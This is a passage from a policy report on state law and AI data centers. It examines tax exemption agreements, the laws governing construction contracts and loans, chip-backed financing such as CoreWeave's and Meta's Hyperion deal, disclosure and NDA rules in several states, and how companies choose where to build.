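Virginia's claim about a broken contract has some basis. A company must sign a memorandum of understanding with the state's economic development agency before its data center can use the exemption. The memorandum sets out how the agency will count investment and jobs, and when the company must repay. LeRoy and Tarczynska argue that data center exemptions generally involve such an agreement, in which the state gives up tax revenue in exchange for something it wants.

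A tax exemption agreement can include duties that a state might struggle to impose by regulation. If a state required every data center to open its records to inspectors, some companies would sue. A company that signs an exemption agreement has consented to the audits and reports it requires, and can avoid them by paying the tax. In the Texas example, turning down the agreement would cost the company $625 million on the first set of servers alone, although it could also look for easier terms in another state.

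States already use the exemption for purposes other than jobs. Illinois requires a data center to be carbon neutral or earn a green building certification to qualify. A Virginia bill would have reserved the exemption for data centers with emission-free backup generators, according to MultiState. Good Jobs First wants annual reports on each facility that name its ultimate owner, which would help identify who is behind a special-purpose company. Local governments also bargain with developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) analyzes eight signed agreements in which developers promise benefits to their host communities.

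No state appears to have made its tax exemption depend on how a data center uses AI. New York's exemption comes closest to depending on what the computers do, because it covers "internet data centers", which house the servers for websites. That definition predates the AI boom and is unrelated to safety.

A state could use its existing tools to add an AI condition to a data center's tax agreement. For example, the agreement could require the company to report how many AI chips it installs, who rents them and any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and to repay its tax savings if it reports false information. But the company that signs may not have this information. In Texas, the owner, the operator or an occupant can make the required commitments, and the AI developer may be a fourth company that rents the chips. Auditors would also need much more expertise to check a training run than to count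 40 jobs, and Texas has audited only about one in seven of its qualified data centers.

The 2026 pauses reduce this bargaining power. While Ohio, Illinois and Arizona accept no new applications, they cannot attach conditions to new agreements, and the data centers they approved earlier can keep buying servers under the old terms.

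## Which state's law governs the construction contracts and the loans?

Contracts for a single data center can come under the laws of three states. Construction contracts mostly follow the law of the state where the site is. Large loans often use New York law, wherever the site is. A lender that wants the chips as collateral normally files its claim in the borrower's home state, which is often Delaware. These rules help decide who gets paid and who gets the computers if a project fails.

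### Why building contracts follow the land

Companies can usually choose which state's law governs a contract. A California developer might prefer California law and courts for all its projects, but some states limit that choice for construction contracts.

Under section 272.001 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, if a contract for work on Texas land applies another state's law, or sends disputes to another state's courts or arbitrators, the party doing the work can void that term, but the developer can't. A Louisiana statute, R.S. 9:2779, makes such terms void even if nobody objects, but only if at least one party is domiciled in Louisiana. In 2001 the federal appeals court that covers both states held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides the Louisiana statute when the parties have agreed to arbitrate outside Louisiana.

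State law also determines what happens when a builder isn't paid. The builder can usually claim a mechanic's lien, a right to have the property sold to cover the debt. The construction lender will have a mortgage on the same property, so each state needs a rule for who gets paid first.

In New York, priority between lenders and contractors mostly depends on filing dates. A construction lender that records its mortgage and files its loan contract on time generally comes ahead of contractors for any money it advanced before they filed their liens. Under section 43-21 of Virginia's code, a mortgage that predates the work keeps first claim on the land, but the contractors have first claim on the building.

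Suppose a developer fails, owing its lender $600 million and an electrical contractor $50 million. The unfinished data center sells for $400 million, with $350 million for the building and $50 million for the land. In New York, a lender that had filed correctly and advanced all its money before the contractor filed would take the whole $400 million. In Virginia, the contractor would be paid in full from the building's share, and the lender would get the remaining $350 million of the total.

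Texas dates these liens from the first visible work or delivery of materials, so a lender that records its mortgage even a day later can rank behind every contractor on the job. A lender that records in time can still lose priority over items that are easy to remove. In 1974 the Texas Supreme Court ranked a supplier of dishwashers and garbage disposals ahead of an earlier mortgage on an apartment complex. A supplier of backup generators could try the same argument.

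Four other differences in state law affect who can build a data center and what it costs.

California's section 7031 bars an unlicensed contractor from suing for payment and lets the customer recover everything it has paid, even if the work was good. An out-of-state builder that was paid $300 million for a finished data center could have to return all of it if the builder lacked the right license. Texas licenses electricians and air-conditioning contractors under its Occupations Code but has no state license for general contractors.

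Developers often want contractors to cover the cost of accidents, even those that are partly the developer's fault. Georgia's section 13-8-2 forbids this only when the developer was solely to blame. Chapter 151 of the Texas Insurance Code generally forbids making a contractor pay for the developer's share of the fault, except for injuries to the contractor's own workers. If a crane collapse did $10 million of damage to a neighbor's property and the developer was 40% at fault, a carefully worded contract under Georgia law could make the contractor pay the full amount. Under Texas law, the developer would normally have to pay its own $4 million share.

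Prevailing wage laws set minimum pay by trade and area, often close to union rates. The Texas law, chapter 2258 of the Government Code, covers public works, so it normally doesn't apply to a private data center. New York's Labor Law also covers many private projects that cost more than $5 million and get at least 30% of their construction costs from public funds, and it counts some tax savings as public funds. Contractors building a $1 billion data center with $300 million in qualifying public funds could therefore have to pay prevailing wages.

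In Texas, a lender whose mortgage allows it can foreclose without a lawsuit. It must give 21 days' notice and sell the property at an auction held on the first Tuesday of the month. In New York, the lender generally has to sue, which can take years.

### How the loans are arranged

Pillsbury's *Guide to Data Centers* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, using a composite of several real projects. An investment fund sets up a special-purpose company to own the land and buildings. That company leases the site to an operator affiliated with the developer, and the operator leases space inside to technology companies. Rent passes back up the chain and repays the lenders.

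The special-purpose company keeps the project's debts separate from everyone else's. If the developer goes bankrupt because of a failed project in another state, its creditors normally can't take this site. Lenders to this site normally can't pursue the developer's other property if the site fails, unless someone has guaranteed the loan.

Many of these companies are Delaware limited liability companies (LLCs), even if they have no office or employees there. Delaware lets owners set most of a company's internal rules by contract, and lenders' lawyers know its law well. New York's General Obligations Law lets parties choose New York law for most contracts worth at least $250,000, including loans, even if the deal has no other connection to the state.

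The law of the state where the land is located still applies to the land, so a mortgage on an Ohio site depends on Ohio's recording and foreclosure rules even if the loan agreement uses New York law. Lenders can avoid some of this difficulty by also taking the ownership interests in the special-purpose company as collateral. If the borrower defaults, they can sell the company instead of foreclosing on the land, and the company will usually keep its site, leases and customers.

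Investors also want to know who will pay the rent. KBRA (2026), a credit rating agency, rated $14 billion of notes for a 974 MW campus in Washtenaw County, Michigan. Related Digital and Blackstone formed a special-purpose company to issue the notes. An Oracle subsidiary leases all four buildings, and Oracle Corporation guarantees the leases. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) found that when a large company backs a whole campus this way, the bonds' credit rating tracks the company's own.

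### Who owns Hyperion?

Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is one of the best-documented examples. In October, Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80% of the venture that owns the campus and Meta would keep 20%. The partners committed about $27 billion for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and Meta withdrew about $3 billion.

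Meta is also the tenant. Its leases begin in 2029 and last four years, and it can extend them to 20 years in total. The first four years commit it to about $12.3 billion. Because four years is a short lease for such expensive buildings, Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and certain other conditions are met, it must pay the difference if the campus is worth less than an agreed threshold. The threshold starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. For example, if the threshold were $20 billion when Meta left and the campus were worth $14 billion, Meta would owe $6 billion.

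The borrower is Beignet Investor LLC, a Delaware company. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* puts its debt at $27.3 billion. Blue Owl's 80% share of the development budget would be $21.6 billion, and the additional debt probably covers interest and other financing costs. The investment manager PIMCO and other investors bought the bonds in a private offering.

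Another company, Laidley LLC, signed the contract for Hyperion's electricity. The utility, Entergy Louisiana, sought approval for three gas-fired generators to serve the campus. In that case, the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review* described Laidley as a Meta subsidiary that owned the data center. The contract lasts 15 years. According to S&P Global, its minimum bills are meant to cover the full cost of the generators, but the fee for ending the contract early would not cover it. Critics objected that the contract bound Laidley and not Meta.

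The Blue Owl deal made that objection more serious. Beignet now owns Laidley, which is still the only company that signed the power contract, according to the *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents critics of the project. Meta guarantees its rent and other payments to Blue Owl, but Earthjustice argues that it may no longer guarantee the power contract. Earthjustice also found that Beignet registered in Delaware on August 20, 2025, the day the commission approved the generators. Earthjustice reported that the commission declined to investigate. The dispute leaves open whether Meta would have to pay Laidley's power bills if it left.

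Meta's announcement doesn't name the law that governs the bonds or the leases. New York law probably governs the bonds, because it is the usual choice for deals of this size. Louisiana law governs the land in any case.

Who owns the servers must also be partly inferred. Meta's description of the $27 billion budget doesn't mention them, so Meta probably buys them separately and could remove them when a lease ends. In that case the bondholders would have a claim on a building with power and cooling but no chips.

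Meta has since announced a similar venture with the investment firm BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas.

| Campus | Owner | Debt | Tenant | Lease | What supports the debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 80% Blue Owl funds, 20% Meta | $27.3 billion | Meta | Four years, extendable to 20 | Meta's rent and residual value guarantee |
| El Paso, Texas | 80% BlackRock, 20% Meta | $12.5 billion | Meta | Four years, extendable to 20 | Meta's rent and residual value guarantees |
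| Washtenaw County, Michigan | Special-purpose company formed by Related Digital and Blackstone | $14 billion | Oracle subsidiary | Four leases covering the whole campus | Rent guaranteed by Oracle Corporation |

### How a lender makes a claim on chips

Loans secured by chips follow different rules because chips are movable. Every state has adopted Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on using movable property as collateral, although some have changed parts of it.

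The borrower signs an agreement that gives the lender a claim on the chips. The lender then files a public notice, called a financing statement, which protects its claim against most other creditors and in bankruptcy. The lender normally files where the borrower is "located", which section 9-307 defines for a corporation or an LLC as the state where it is organized. A Delaware LLC with chips in Ohio and Texas therefore needs only one filing, in Delaware. That filing remains valid if the LLC moves the chips from Ohio to Texas. If the company becomes a Texas LLC, the lender generally has four months to file again in Texas.

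This is convenient for lenders but not for anyone trying to find chips. The notice identifies the borrower and describes the collateral, sometimes only as "all assets", and it doesn't have to say which building the chips are in. Someone searching Ohio's records for claims on chips located there could easily miss them.

The location of equipment matters more if the equipment becomes a fixture, meaning it is so closely connected to a building that real estate law treats it as part of the property. Most courts consider how firmly it is attached, whether it is adapted to the building and whether the installer meant it to stay. Server racks that technicians replace every few years probably aren't fixtures, but transformers and cooling pipes are more likely to be.

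Louisiana has its own test, in article 466 of its Civil Code. Attached items are part of a building if they serve to complete a building of that general type "without regard to its specific use". The article gives cooling and electrical systems as examples. Hyperion's ordinary air conditioning would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a liquid cooling system designed for AI servers would.

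A lender that has financed fixtures will usually file in the local land records too, because otherwise a mortgage lender may have priority over it. Under Article 9, a lender that paid for the equipment can take priority over an earlier mortgage by filing there before installation or within 20 days afterward. But a construction mortgage usually keeps priority if the equipment was installed before the building was finished. Article 9 also protects lenders with claims on some easily removed machines, so a chip lender that filed in Delaware before installation would probably have priority over a mortgage lender even if a court called the servers fixtures.

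### A loan secured on chips

CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to other companies, has borrowed heavily against those chips. In May, its *Credit Agreement* (2026) set up a loan of up to $3.1 billion, arranged by Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG. The borrower is a special-purpose Delaware company, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC, but New York law governs the loan.

The loan covers about 71% of the cost of the chips and related equipment, so the full amount would support about $4.3 billion of purchases. By Epoch AI's estimates, that would buy servers and networking for about 167 MW of IT power, or the equivalent of roughly 130,000 to 200,000 H100s at the chip densities of New Carlisle and Colossus 2. Working together at a third of their peak speed, that many H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 18 to 26 days. The chips may be spread out, because the agreement lists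 four data center sites, whose names are redacted in the public version.

The lenders know much more than the public does. Within 60 days of each borrowing, the company must give them the serial numbers of the server racks it bought. It must also try to provide chip serial numbers if it receives a list of them. Lenders also get monthly reports on construction and installation, quarterly operating reports and a right to inspect the company's properties. Sastry and colleagues wanted governments to have better information about who holds large amounts of computing power. These lenders already have some of that information, though serial numbers don't show what the chips are computing.

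The collateral covers nearly everything the special-purpose company owns, including its chips and customer contracts, and the ownership of the company itself. CoreWeave's parent company guarantees the debt. The borrower generally can't sell its chip servers while the loan is outstanding, even under an exception that lets it dispose of other worn-out equipment.

Two other CoreWeave loans from 2026 rely on customer contracts in different ways. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) describes an $8.5 billion loan from March as the first chip-backed financing to receive an investment-grade rating. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion support it. A $2.6 billion loan from August looks riskier. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) reports that the loan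 lasts about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average only about three. CoreWeave would need to renew those contracts or find new customers to cover the last two years, when the chips will probably be worth less.

### What happens to the chips after a default?

Suppose a customer stops paying CoreWeave and the special-purpose company misses a monthly payment on the May loan. The special-purpose company must notify the lenders' agent within three business days after its officers learn of the default. CoreWeave can fix the default by putting in enough cash within 30 days of the payment date. If it doesn't, the lenders can demand repayment of the whole debt and direct U.S. Bank Trust Company, which holds the collateral rights for them, to use its powers under Article 9.

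Article 9 lets a lender take the chips or disable them in place without going to court, as long as it does not breach the peace. Louisiana is stricter and generally requires a court process or the borrower's consent after default. If some of the chips were in Louisiana, the lenders might argue that New York law governed their remedies, but a Louisiana court might not let them skip the state's procedure.

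The chips may also be in somebody else's building. The loan agreement requires the company to try to get landlords to sign agreements giving the lenders access. If a landlord hasn't signed and won't let the lenders in, they will probably need a court order. A bankruptcy filing would stop the lenders from seizing the chips until a federal court allowed it or the case ended.

The lenders might prefer to leave the chips where they are. They could sell the special-purpose company to a new owner, who would take over its chips and remaining customer contracts. This is an inference from the lenders' collateral, but it makes commercial sense because working chips can earn the lenders money. Chips moved into storage would lose value and need another building with enough power and cooling.

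Article 9 wouldn't stop the lenders from moving the chips to another state after seizing them. The chips might lose a tax exemption, and federal export controls could apply if the chips left the country. The lenders would have to notify the borrower before a sale and act in a "commercially reasonable" way. This usually means trying to get a good price, so a lender that turned down the highest bidder over AI safety concerns might have to defend that decision in court.

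The Securities and Exchange Commission is the regulator most likely to hear about a serious default, because CoreWeave is a listed company. CoreWeave normally has four business days to report an event that makes a large debt due early, if the debt is material to investors. It might not have to report a missed payment that it quickly made up. State utility regulators could find out if a data center stopped paying for power, as the Louisiana commission presumably would if Laidley stopped paying Entergy. No state agency appears to have a general right to be told that a lender has taken over AI chips or moved them.

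A regulator could also cause a default unintentionally. Under the May agreement, a court or agency can trigger a default by suspending the main customer contracts or a data center lease, unless the company arranges an acceptable replacement within 90 days. So if a state ordered a data center to stop serving an AI developer because the developer's model was dangerous, the lenders might gain the right to take the chips and sell them. To keep those chips switched off, the order would have to bind the lenders and any buyer as well as the original operator.

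## What must an operating data center disclose, and to whom?

State agencies mostly collect figures on a data center's electricity, water and fuel, and in Texas most operators didn't answer when the state asked for them. Agencies get much less information about the computers inside than CoreWeave's lenders do, who receive serial numbers for the server racks they finance.

### Electricity and water reports

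California adopted some of the most detailed reporting rules on September 21, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven data center bills. CalMatters' *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026) called this a pivot from his past vetoes. He vetoed a water-reporting bill in 2025, writing that he was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements about operational details", according to Bisnow. Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026) reports that the new laws also make developers pay for grid and water upgrades and deny data centers blanket exemptions from environmental review.

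One of the seven, AB 1577, applies to data centers with an electrical capacity of 10 MW or more. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026), an operator must give the California Energy Commission the site's name, address, floor area and expected peak demand when the site first draws power. At least once a year after that, the operator must report monthly figures for total electricity use, peak demand, fuel burned on site and the power capacity of the installed computing equipment. Publicly funded research facilities are exempt.

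The commission can publish this information only as anonymous totals, so residents can't look up a particular data center. The act contains no penalty for failing to report. The May version was stricter, covering sites of 500 kilowatts or more and requiring monthly reports, according to DLA Piper's *California bills and federal actions focus on data center water* (2026).

California has separate water rules, which apply to data centers of any size. One law requires owners or operators to estimate their water use when they apply for a business license, and to report the past year's actual use when they renew it (GovBuddy's *AB 2619* (2026)). They make both reports under penalty of perjury, a felony in California. Another of the seven laws bars cities and counties from approving a new data center until the developer has supplied a water assessment and details of the expected workforce. From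 2028, developers will also need a drought plan (CalMatters' *AB 2469* (2026)).

Florida collects its water information mainly through permits. Under Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026), a data center of 50 MW or more that wants at least 100,000 gallons a day must list every source of water, how much it will use and how much it will lose. Every data center of 50 MW or more needs a hearing before it can get a water permit. Minnesota also requires data centers to report their estimated water use and its sources, according to WilmerHale's *State Regulation of Data Centers*. An estimate made before opening helps a water supplier plan, but it doesn't show how much water the data center later uses.

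In Pennsylvania, operators must report their electricity, natural gas and water use for the previous calendar year to the state's Department of Environmental Protection. Governor Josh Shapiro imposed this requirement in an order he signed on August 18 (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply*, 2026). Virginia gets much of its information from companies that use its data center tax exemption. They report their jobs, investment and tax savings to the state's economic development agency, which publishes totals.

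| Rule | Threshold | What operators report | How often | Who sees it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1577 | 10 MW | Electricity, fuel, on-site generation, capacity of computing equipment | At opening, then at least annually | Energy Commission; the public sees anonymous totals | None in the act |
| California, AB 2619 | None | Water use and sources; cooling type at renewal | At licensing and each renewal | City or county; the water supplier also gets the first estimate | Perjury charge for false reports |
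| Florida, SB 484 | 50 MW and 100,000 gallons a day | Water sources, amounts and losses; conservation plan | With each application for a permit or a change to one | Water management district or state agency, with a hearing | An incomplete application can fail |
| Pennsylvania, 2026 order | Above 25 MW for the agreement that developers sign | Electricity, natural gas, water | Annually | DEP | Set in each developer's agreement |
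| Texas, water survey | Data centers that the water board surveys | Water use | Annually | Texas Water Development Board | Class C misdemeanor for not answering |
| Texas, 2026 audit | 75 MW for verification, 25 MW for community questions | Subsidies, power, water, community measures, owners | Once | ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission | Denial of a grid connection |

More states may require recurring reports. In an April review, MultiState (2026) found that many state bills would do so for data centers as small as 10 MW.

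### What Texas asked, and who answered

Texas had trouble getting data centers to answer its surveys before Governor Abbott ordered his audit. Only 17% responded to a mandatory survey by the Texas Water Development Board, officials told lawmakers in June. E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (2026) reports that the response rate to the Public Utility Commission's own survey was below 30%. Failing to answer the water board can be a Class C misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $500, which is unlikely to deter the owner of a billion-dollar campus.

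It is less clear whether companies had to answer the commission's survey. E&E News calls it voluntary, but in his August letter Abbott accused some data centers of failing to comply and cited the General Appropriations Act, the state's budget law. The accounts might differ because a budget law can order an agency to collect information without requiring companies to provide it.

The August letter gave companies a much better reason to answer, because a project that didn't comply with the audit would lose its chance to connect to the grid. Abbott wanted five kinds of information from each project:

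- every tax break, grant or other public subsidy it had received or expected;
- its projected annual and peak electricity use, how much it would take from the grid, and its progress in building or buying its own generation;
- its projected annual and peak water use, its sources and its cooling technology;
- what it was doing for neighbors about noise, light, traffic, setbacks and emergencies;
- who owned it and who held controlling interests.

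According to Walton, ERCOT would verify whether about 300 data centers of 75 MW or more were ready to build, and separately review how projects of 25 MW or more would affect communities. The 25 MW threshold probably explains why ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers. It released the community questions on September 18 (Weber 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*). Any project that didn't respond or failed verification would be disqualified from Batch Zero, the first group in line for connection (Inside Climate News, *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*).

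The threat worked only on companies that still needed a connection, not on operating data centers, which are best able to report their actual use. The audit also asked for information only once, and much of what it collected was projections. A company could describe a closed-loop cooling system in September 2026 and never have to tell the auditors how much water it used in 2028.

Filling that gap would probably take legislation. In June, Abbott (2026) proposed that large data centers report their electricity and water use every year. The commission and ERCOT have also asked lawmakers to make data centers register with them, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*. The legislature can take up both ideas in January.

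### Noise, generators and closure

Noise limits usually come from cities and counties. California's AB 1577 requires developers to estimate the average and maximum sound at the loudest point on the property line, but it doesn't cap either. In rural Texas, where counties can do little about land use, neighbors may have to rely on the state's disorderly conduct law. That law presumes a noise is unreasonable only if it exceeds 85 decibels after an officer or magistrate has warned whoever is making it. A data center can hum all night at 70 decibels, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner, without reaching that level.

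Backup generators have stricter rules because they need air permits. Federal rules let an emergency diesel generator run as long as necessary in an emergency, but generally allow only 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance. State permits often add limits on fuel or emissions and require the operator to keep logs. Pennsylvania may go further, because Governor Shapiro's order has the Department of Environmental Protection consider the combined effect of many generators at one site and whether to regulate generators that also supply the grid, according to DLA Piper (2026).

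Generator permits can also reveal a data center's size when its owner won't discuss it. If a company seeks a permit for 50 generators of 3 MW each, it probably expects to need somewhat less than 150 MW, since operators keep spares. Virginia posts online the air permits it issues to data centers.

Closure is the least regulated stage. No state appears to have a statute requiring operators of data centers in general to remove their equipment and guarantee the money for removal, as Texas requires of operators of wind and solar farms on leased land. Closure duties come mainly from utility contracts, leases and local permit conditions. Ordinary waste law covers leftover diesel and batteries. If a California operator removed half its servers, its next annual report should show a drop in computing capacity, but the operator wouldn't have to report where the chips went.

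### Nondisclosure agreements

Residents may not learn about a project until long after officials do. Before sharing its plans, a developer often asks a county or a state economic development agency to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). The officials promise to keep details private, such as which company will occupy the site and where its power will come from (Columbia Gorge News). Developers want this partly because landowners may raise their prices if they learn that Google or Meta is the buyer. An NDA can't normally override a public records law, but those laws often exempt trade secrets and business negotiations.

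An earlier version of Florida's SB 484 would have banned agencies from signing these agreements and voided contracts that broke the rule (Avila, Yarborough and Gaetz, *CS for CS for SB 484*, 2026). The legislature dropped the ban before passing the bill, according to *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (Florida Phoenix, 2026). The final law does limit another kind of secrecy. Any company can ask a Florida economic development agency to keep its plans confidential for 12 months, and most can get a 12-month extension, but data centers no longer can.

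An order by Pennsylvania's governor stops agencies under his control from signing new NDAs with data center projects but leaves existing ones in force, according to Meyer (2026), in *What Shapiro’s new data center order does — and doesn’t*. That is narrower than the governor's August announcement, which called such NDAs "not permissible", and a Columbia Gorge News report that the order barred developers from using them. DLA Piper adds that the order doesn't address agreements with local governments, so townships, which make most of the zoning decisions, can apparently still sign them. A bill described by Pennsylvania House Democrats would prohibit NDAs between data centers and public officials.

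Other parts of Shapiro's order make secrecy harder. *Executive Order 2026-05* (Shapiro, 2026) directed DEP to write a consent agreement for data centers above 25 MW. Developers who sign it commit to public meetings and get their permits one by one. If they don't sign, DEP issues no permits until all their applications are approved. The state also publishes a map of proposed projects. By August, developers had discussed permits with DEP for 58 projects but had applied for permits for only 15.

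### Who may own a data center?

Florida's SB 484 also bars utilities from knowingly supplying data centers of 50 MW or more that are "foreign entities" from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela (The Floridian's *DeSantis Signs Legislation Regulating AI Data Centers, Protections for Ratepayers* (2026)). A company is a foreign entity if one of those governments owns or controls it, or if it or its parent company is organized or has its main office in one of those countries. The law presumes control when someone holds at least 25% of a company's votes or profits.

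Suppose a Chinese state fund holds 30% of the votes in a Delaware company that wants to open a 60 MW data center in Florida. The law presumes that the Chinese government controls the company, so the utility must refuse to supply it. If a private Chinese company held the same 30%, the utility could probably supply the data center, because the 25% test applies to control by a government and a 30% stake doesn't usually make a company a subsidiary. The ban covers only investor-owned utilities, so a city-owned utility could serve either company.

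Texas might adopt a different test, based on a company's majority ownership and the location of its headquarters. The commission and ERCOT want to apply that test to large data centers by extending the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act, a 2021 law on foreign access to critical infrastructure. Arkansas already restricts foreign ownership of cryptocurrency operations, according to WilmerHale, which also warns that federal law may preempt such restrictions.

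These laws mostly address ownership and the grid, and do less to control who uses the chips. Florida's definition of a large customer includes companies that share a site under a colocation agreement, so it may cover a Chinese company that installs its own servers in somebody else's building. The definition probably doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips over the internet from an American cloud provider, even if it rents all of them.

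### What the records leave out about AI

None of the California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Texas measures above requires a company to report how many AI chips it has, who rents them, what training runs it has completed or which models it serves. AB 2619 defines a "hyperscale" data center as one with more than 10,000 servers or 25 MW, but the reports don't include a server count. AB 1577 requires whoever runs the building to report, "regardless of the individual parties that may rent or host equipment". The Texas audit covered owners, who may not be the tenants.

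A regulator could still use California's figures to estimate how much AI training a site could do. At the chip densities of New Carlisle and Colossus 2, 100 MW of computing equipment running at a third of its peak speed could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about four to six weeks. But the Energy Commission might not learn how much electricity the site had used until a year later, and it couldn't be sure that the equipment was for AI. Even if it was, a month of training could look the same as a month of heavy inference.

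Of these records, a technical form for large customers joining the Texas grid comes closest to covering AI training. During a big training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so a campus's power use can swing within seconds. These swings can damage power plants. ERCOT (2025) therefore asks customers how much and how often their demand will vary because of a "machine learning computational process". It also asks how much computing a site could move outside ERCOT's region if it lost power. The answers might show that a company expected to train models there, but they would not identify the model or the size of the run.

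Companies have reasons to resist even the existing reports. The Data Center Coalition raised operational and security concerns about California's 2025 water bill, according to Particle's *Newsom Vetoes Data Center Water-Reporting Bill, Advances Other Water Measures*. A detailed plan of a site's power and cooling could help a saboteur, and a competitor might infer from the site's electricity use how fast a company was adding chips. GovTech reported that opponents of AB 1577 also argued that the bill unfairly singled out one industry.

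Assemblymember Diane Papan, who wrote both the vetoed water bill and AB 2619, answered, "You cannot manage what you cannot measure" (Liou, 2026, *Bay Area lawmakers push data center transparency, send bills to Newsom*). Experience in Oregon also weakens the trade secret argument, at least for water. The city of The Dalles sued in 2021 to keep a newspaper from seeing Google's water use, which the city treated as a trade secret. The city gave up the following year, and the figures showed that Google was using more than a quarter of its water. Google now publishes annual water figures for its sites.

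The companies have a stronger case for keeping chip counts and customer names out of public view, because these could reveal an AI developer's plans. But that doesn't rule out confidential reports to a regulator, like the ones CoreWeave gives its lenders.

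## How do companies choose a state, and do restrictions move projects?

Companies choose a state mostly by how soon they can get enough electricity there. Land, network connections and taxes usually come next. A state that tightens its rules can lose projects to its neighbors, but studies disagree widely about how many. After New York and Texas paused approvals in 2026, many projects had to wait, but no company appears to have announced moving one to another state because of the pauses.

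### What companies look for

Developers care most about how soon they can get power, because a grid connection can take four to seven years, by Pillsbury's estimate, and an AI data center earns nothing until it has one. A campus with 1,000 MW of IT power and the chip density of New Carlisle would have the equivalent of about 790,000 H100s. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour each, it would take in nearly $14 billion a year. Without an exemption, Texas's sales tax on its servers and networking equipment would be about $1.6 billion, or six weeks' rent. Even if only a quarter of the rent were profit, the tax would equal less than six months' profit, so a developer would probably pay it to open a year earlier.

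The order of the other factors is less certain and depends partly on what the computers will do.

| Factor, in rough order | Why it matters | For training | For inference that must be fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to power | A site without power earns nothing | Usually decides the site | Usually decides it too, but smaller sites are easier to supply |
| Land | Large campuses need hundreds of acres near transmission lines | Remote land will do | Land near cities is scarce and expensive |
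| Fiber | It carries data in and out | Long routes are acceptable | Short routes can matter as much as power |
| Tax | Companies replace servers every few years | Easier to shop around for | Harder to shop around for |
| Water | Some cooling systems use a lot of it | The company can look for wetter places or use less | The company may have to use less |
| Climate | Cool air makes cooling cheaper | The company can look for cooler places | Users' location limits the choice |
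| Workforce | Construction takes thousands of workers, operation far fewer | Builders may have to bring workers in | Cities have more electricians and technicians |
| Political risk | A vote or an order can stop a project | Another state may do | There may be few alternatives |

Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber. A round trip to a data center 2,000 kilometers away therefore adds about 20 milliseconds, which nobody would notice in a chatbot reply that takes several seconds. The delay matters more in a spoken conversation, or when software has to react to a moving machine. No users are waiting during training, but the chips working on one run need very fast links to each other.

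This helps explain why Northern Virginia leads the country in data centers overall but has none of the five largest AI campuses. The pro-industry essay *Which States Will Win the AI Race?* traces Virginia's lead to federal fiber lines from the 1960s, one of the first four internet exchange points, and the arrival of America Online in the 1990s. Those advantages matter less to a company that needs a gigawatt of power and doesn't mind being far from its users.

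Political risk is the hardest factor to rank, because it can stop a project that does well on everything else. In April 2026, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed half the city council over its support for a $6 billion data center. The developer had agreed to pay for water upgrades and a new fire station, and most of the objections were about how the council had made the deal. After New York's pause, lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said that developers now had to assume a pause could happen anywhere (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). If he is right, political risk probably belongs higher in the table than it did a year ago, but it also becomes less useful for choosing between states.

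### How often does a tax break decide the location?

A tax break attracts a data center only if the company would otherwise have built somewhere else. Economists call this the "but for" question, and nobody can observe the answer directly.

Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), gave one of the highest estimates. In its 2019 review of data center and manufacturing incentives, it estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the sales tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. The 90% figure was a judgment about how sensitive the industry is to the tax. JLARC then used an economic model to estimate what that investment added to the state's economy.

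JLARC interviewed companies and officials for its 2024 report, *Data Centers in Virginia*. It estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs and contributed $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy, mostly through construction. JLARC still considered the exemption important to companies' choices, and said the state could extend it to encourage growth or let it expire to slow growth.

Timothy Bartik, an economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute, reached a much lower figure for incentives in general. In a 2018 paper, he reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies and concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive it. The other 75% or more would have made a similar decision without it. He also thought many of the studies were biased toward finding a large effect.

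A 2022 evaluation for Georgia's state auditors concluded that about 70% of the state's data center investment would have happened without the exemption.

If a state exempts ten similar campuses, JLARC's estimate implies that the exemption attracted nine of them, Georgia's implies three, and Bartik's range implies between almost none and two or three. The case for a tax break can therefore depend on which estimate is used. If JLARC's estimate of 48 cents in revenue for each dollar forgone is based on the same 90%, using the top of Bartik's range instead would lower it to about 13 cents.

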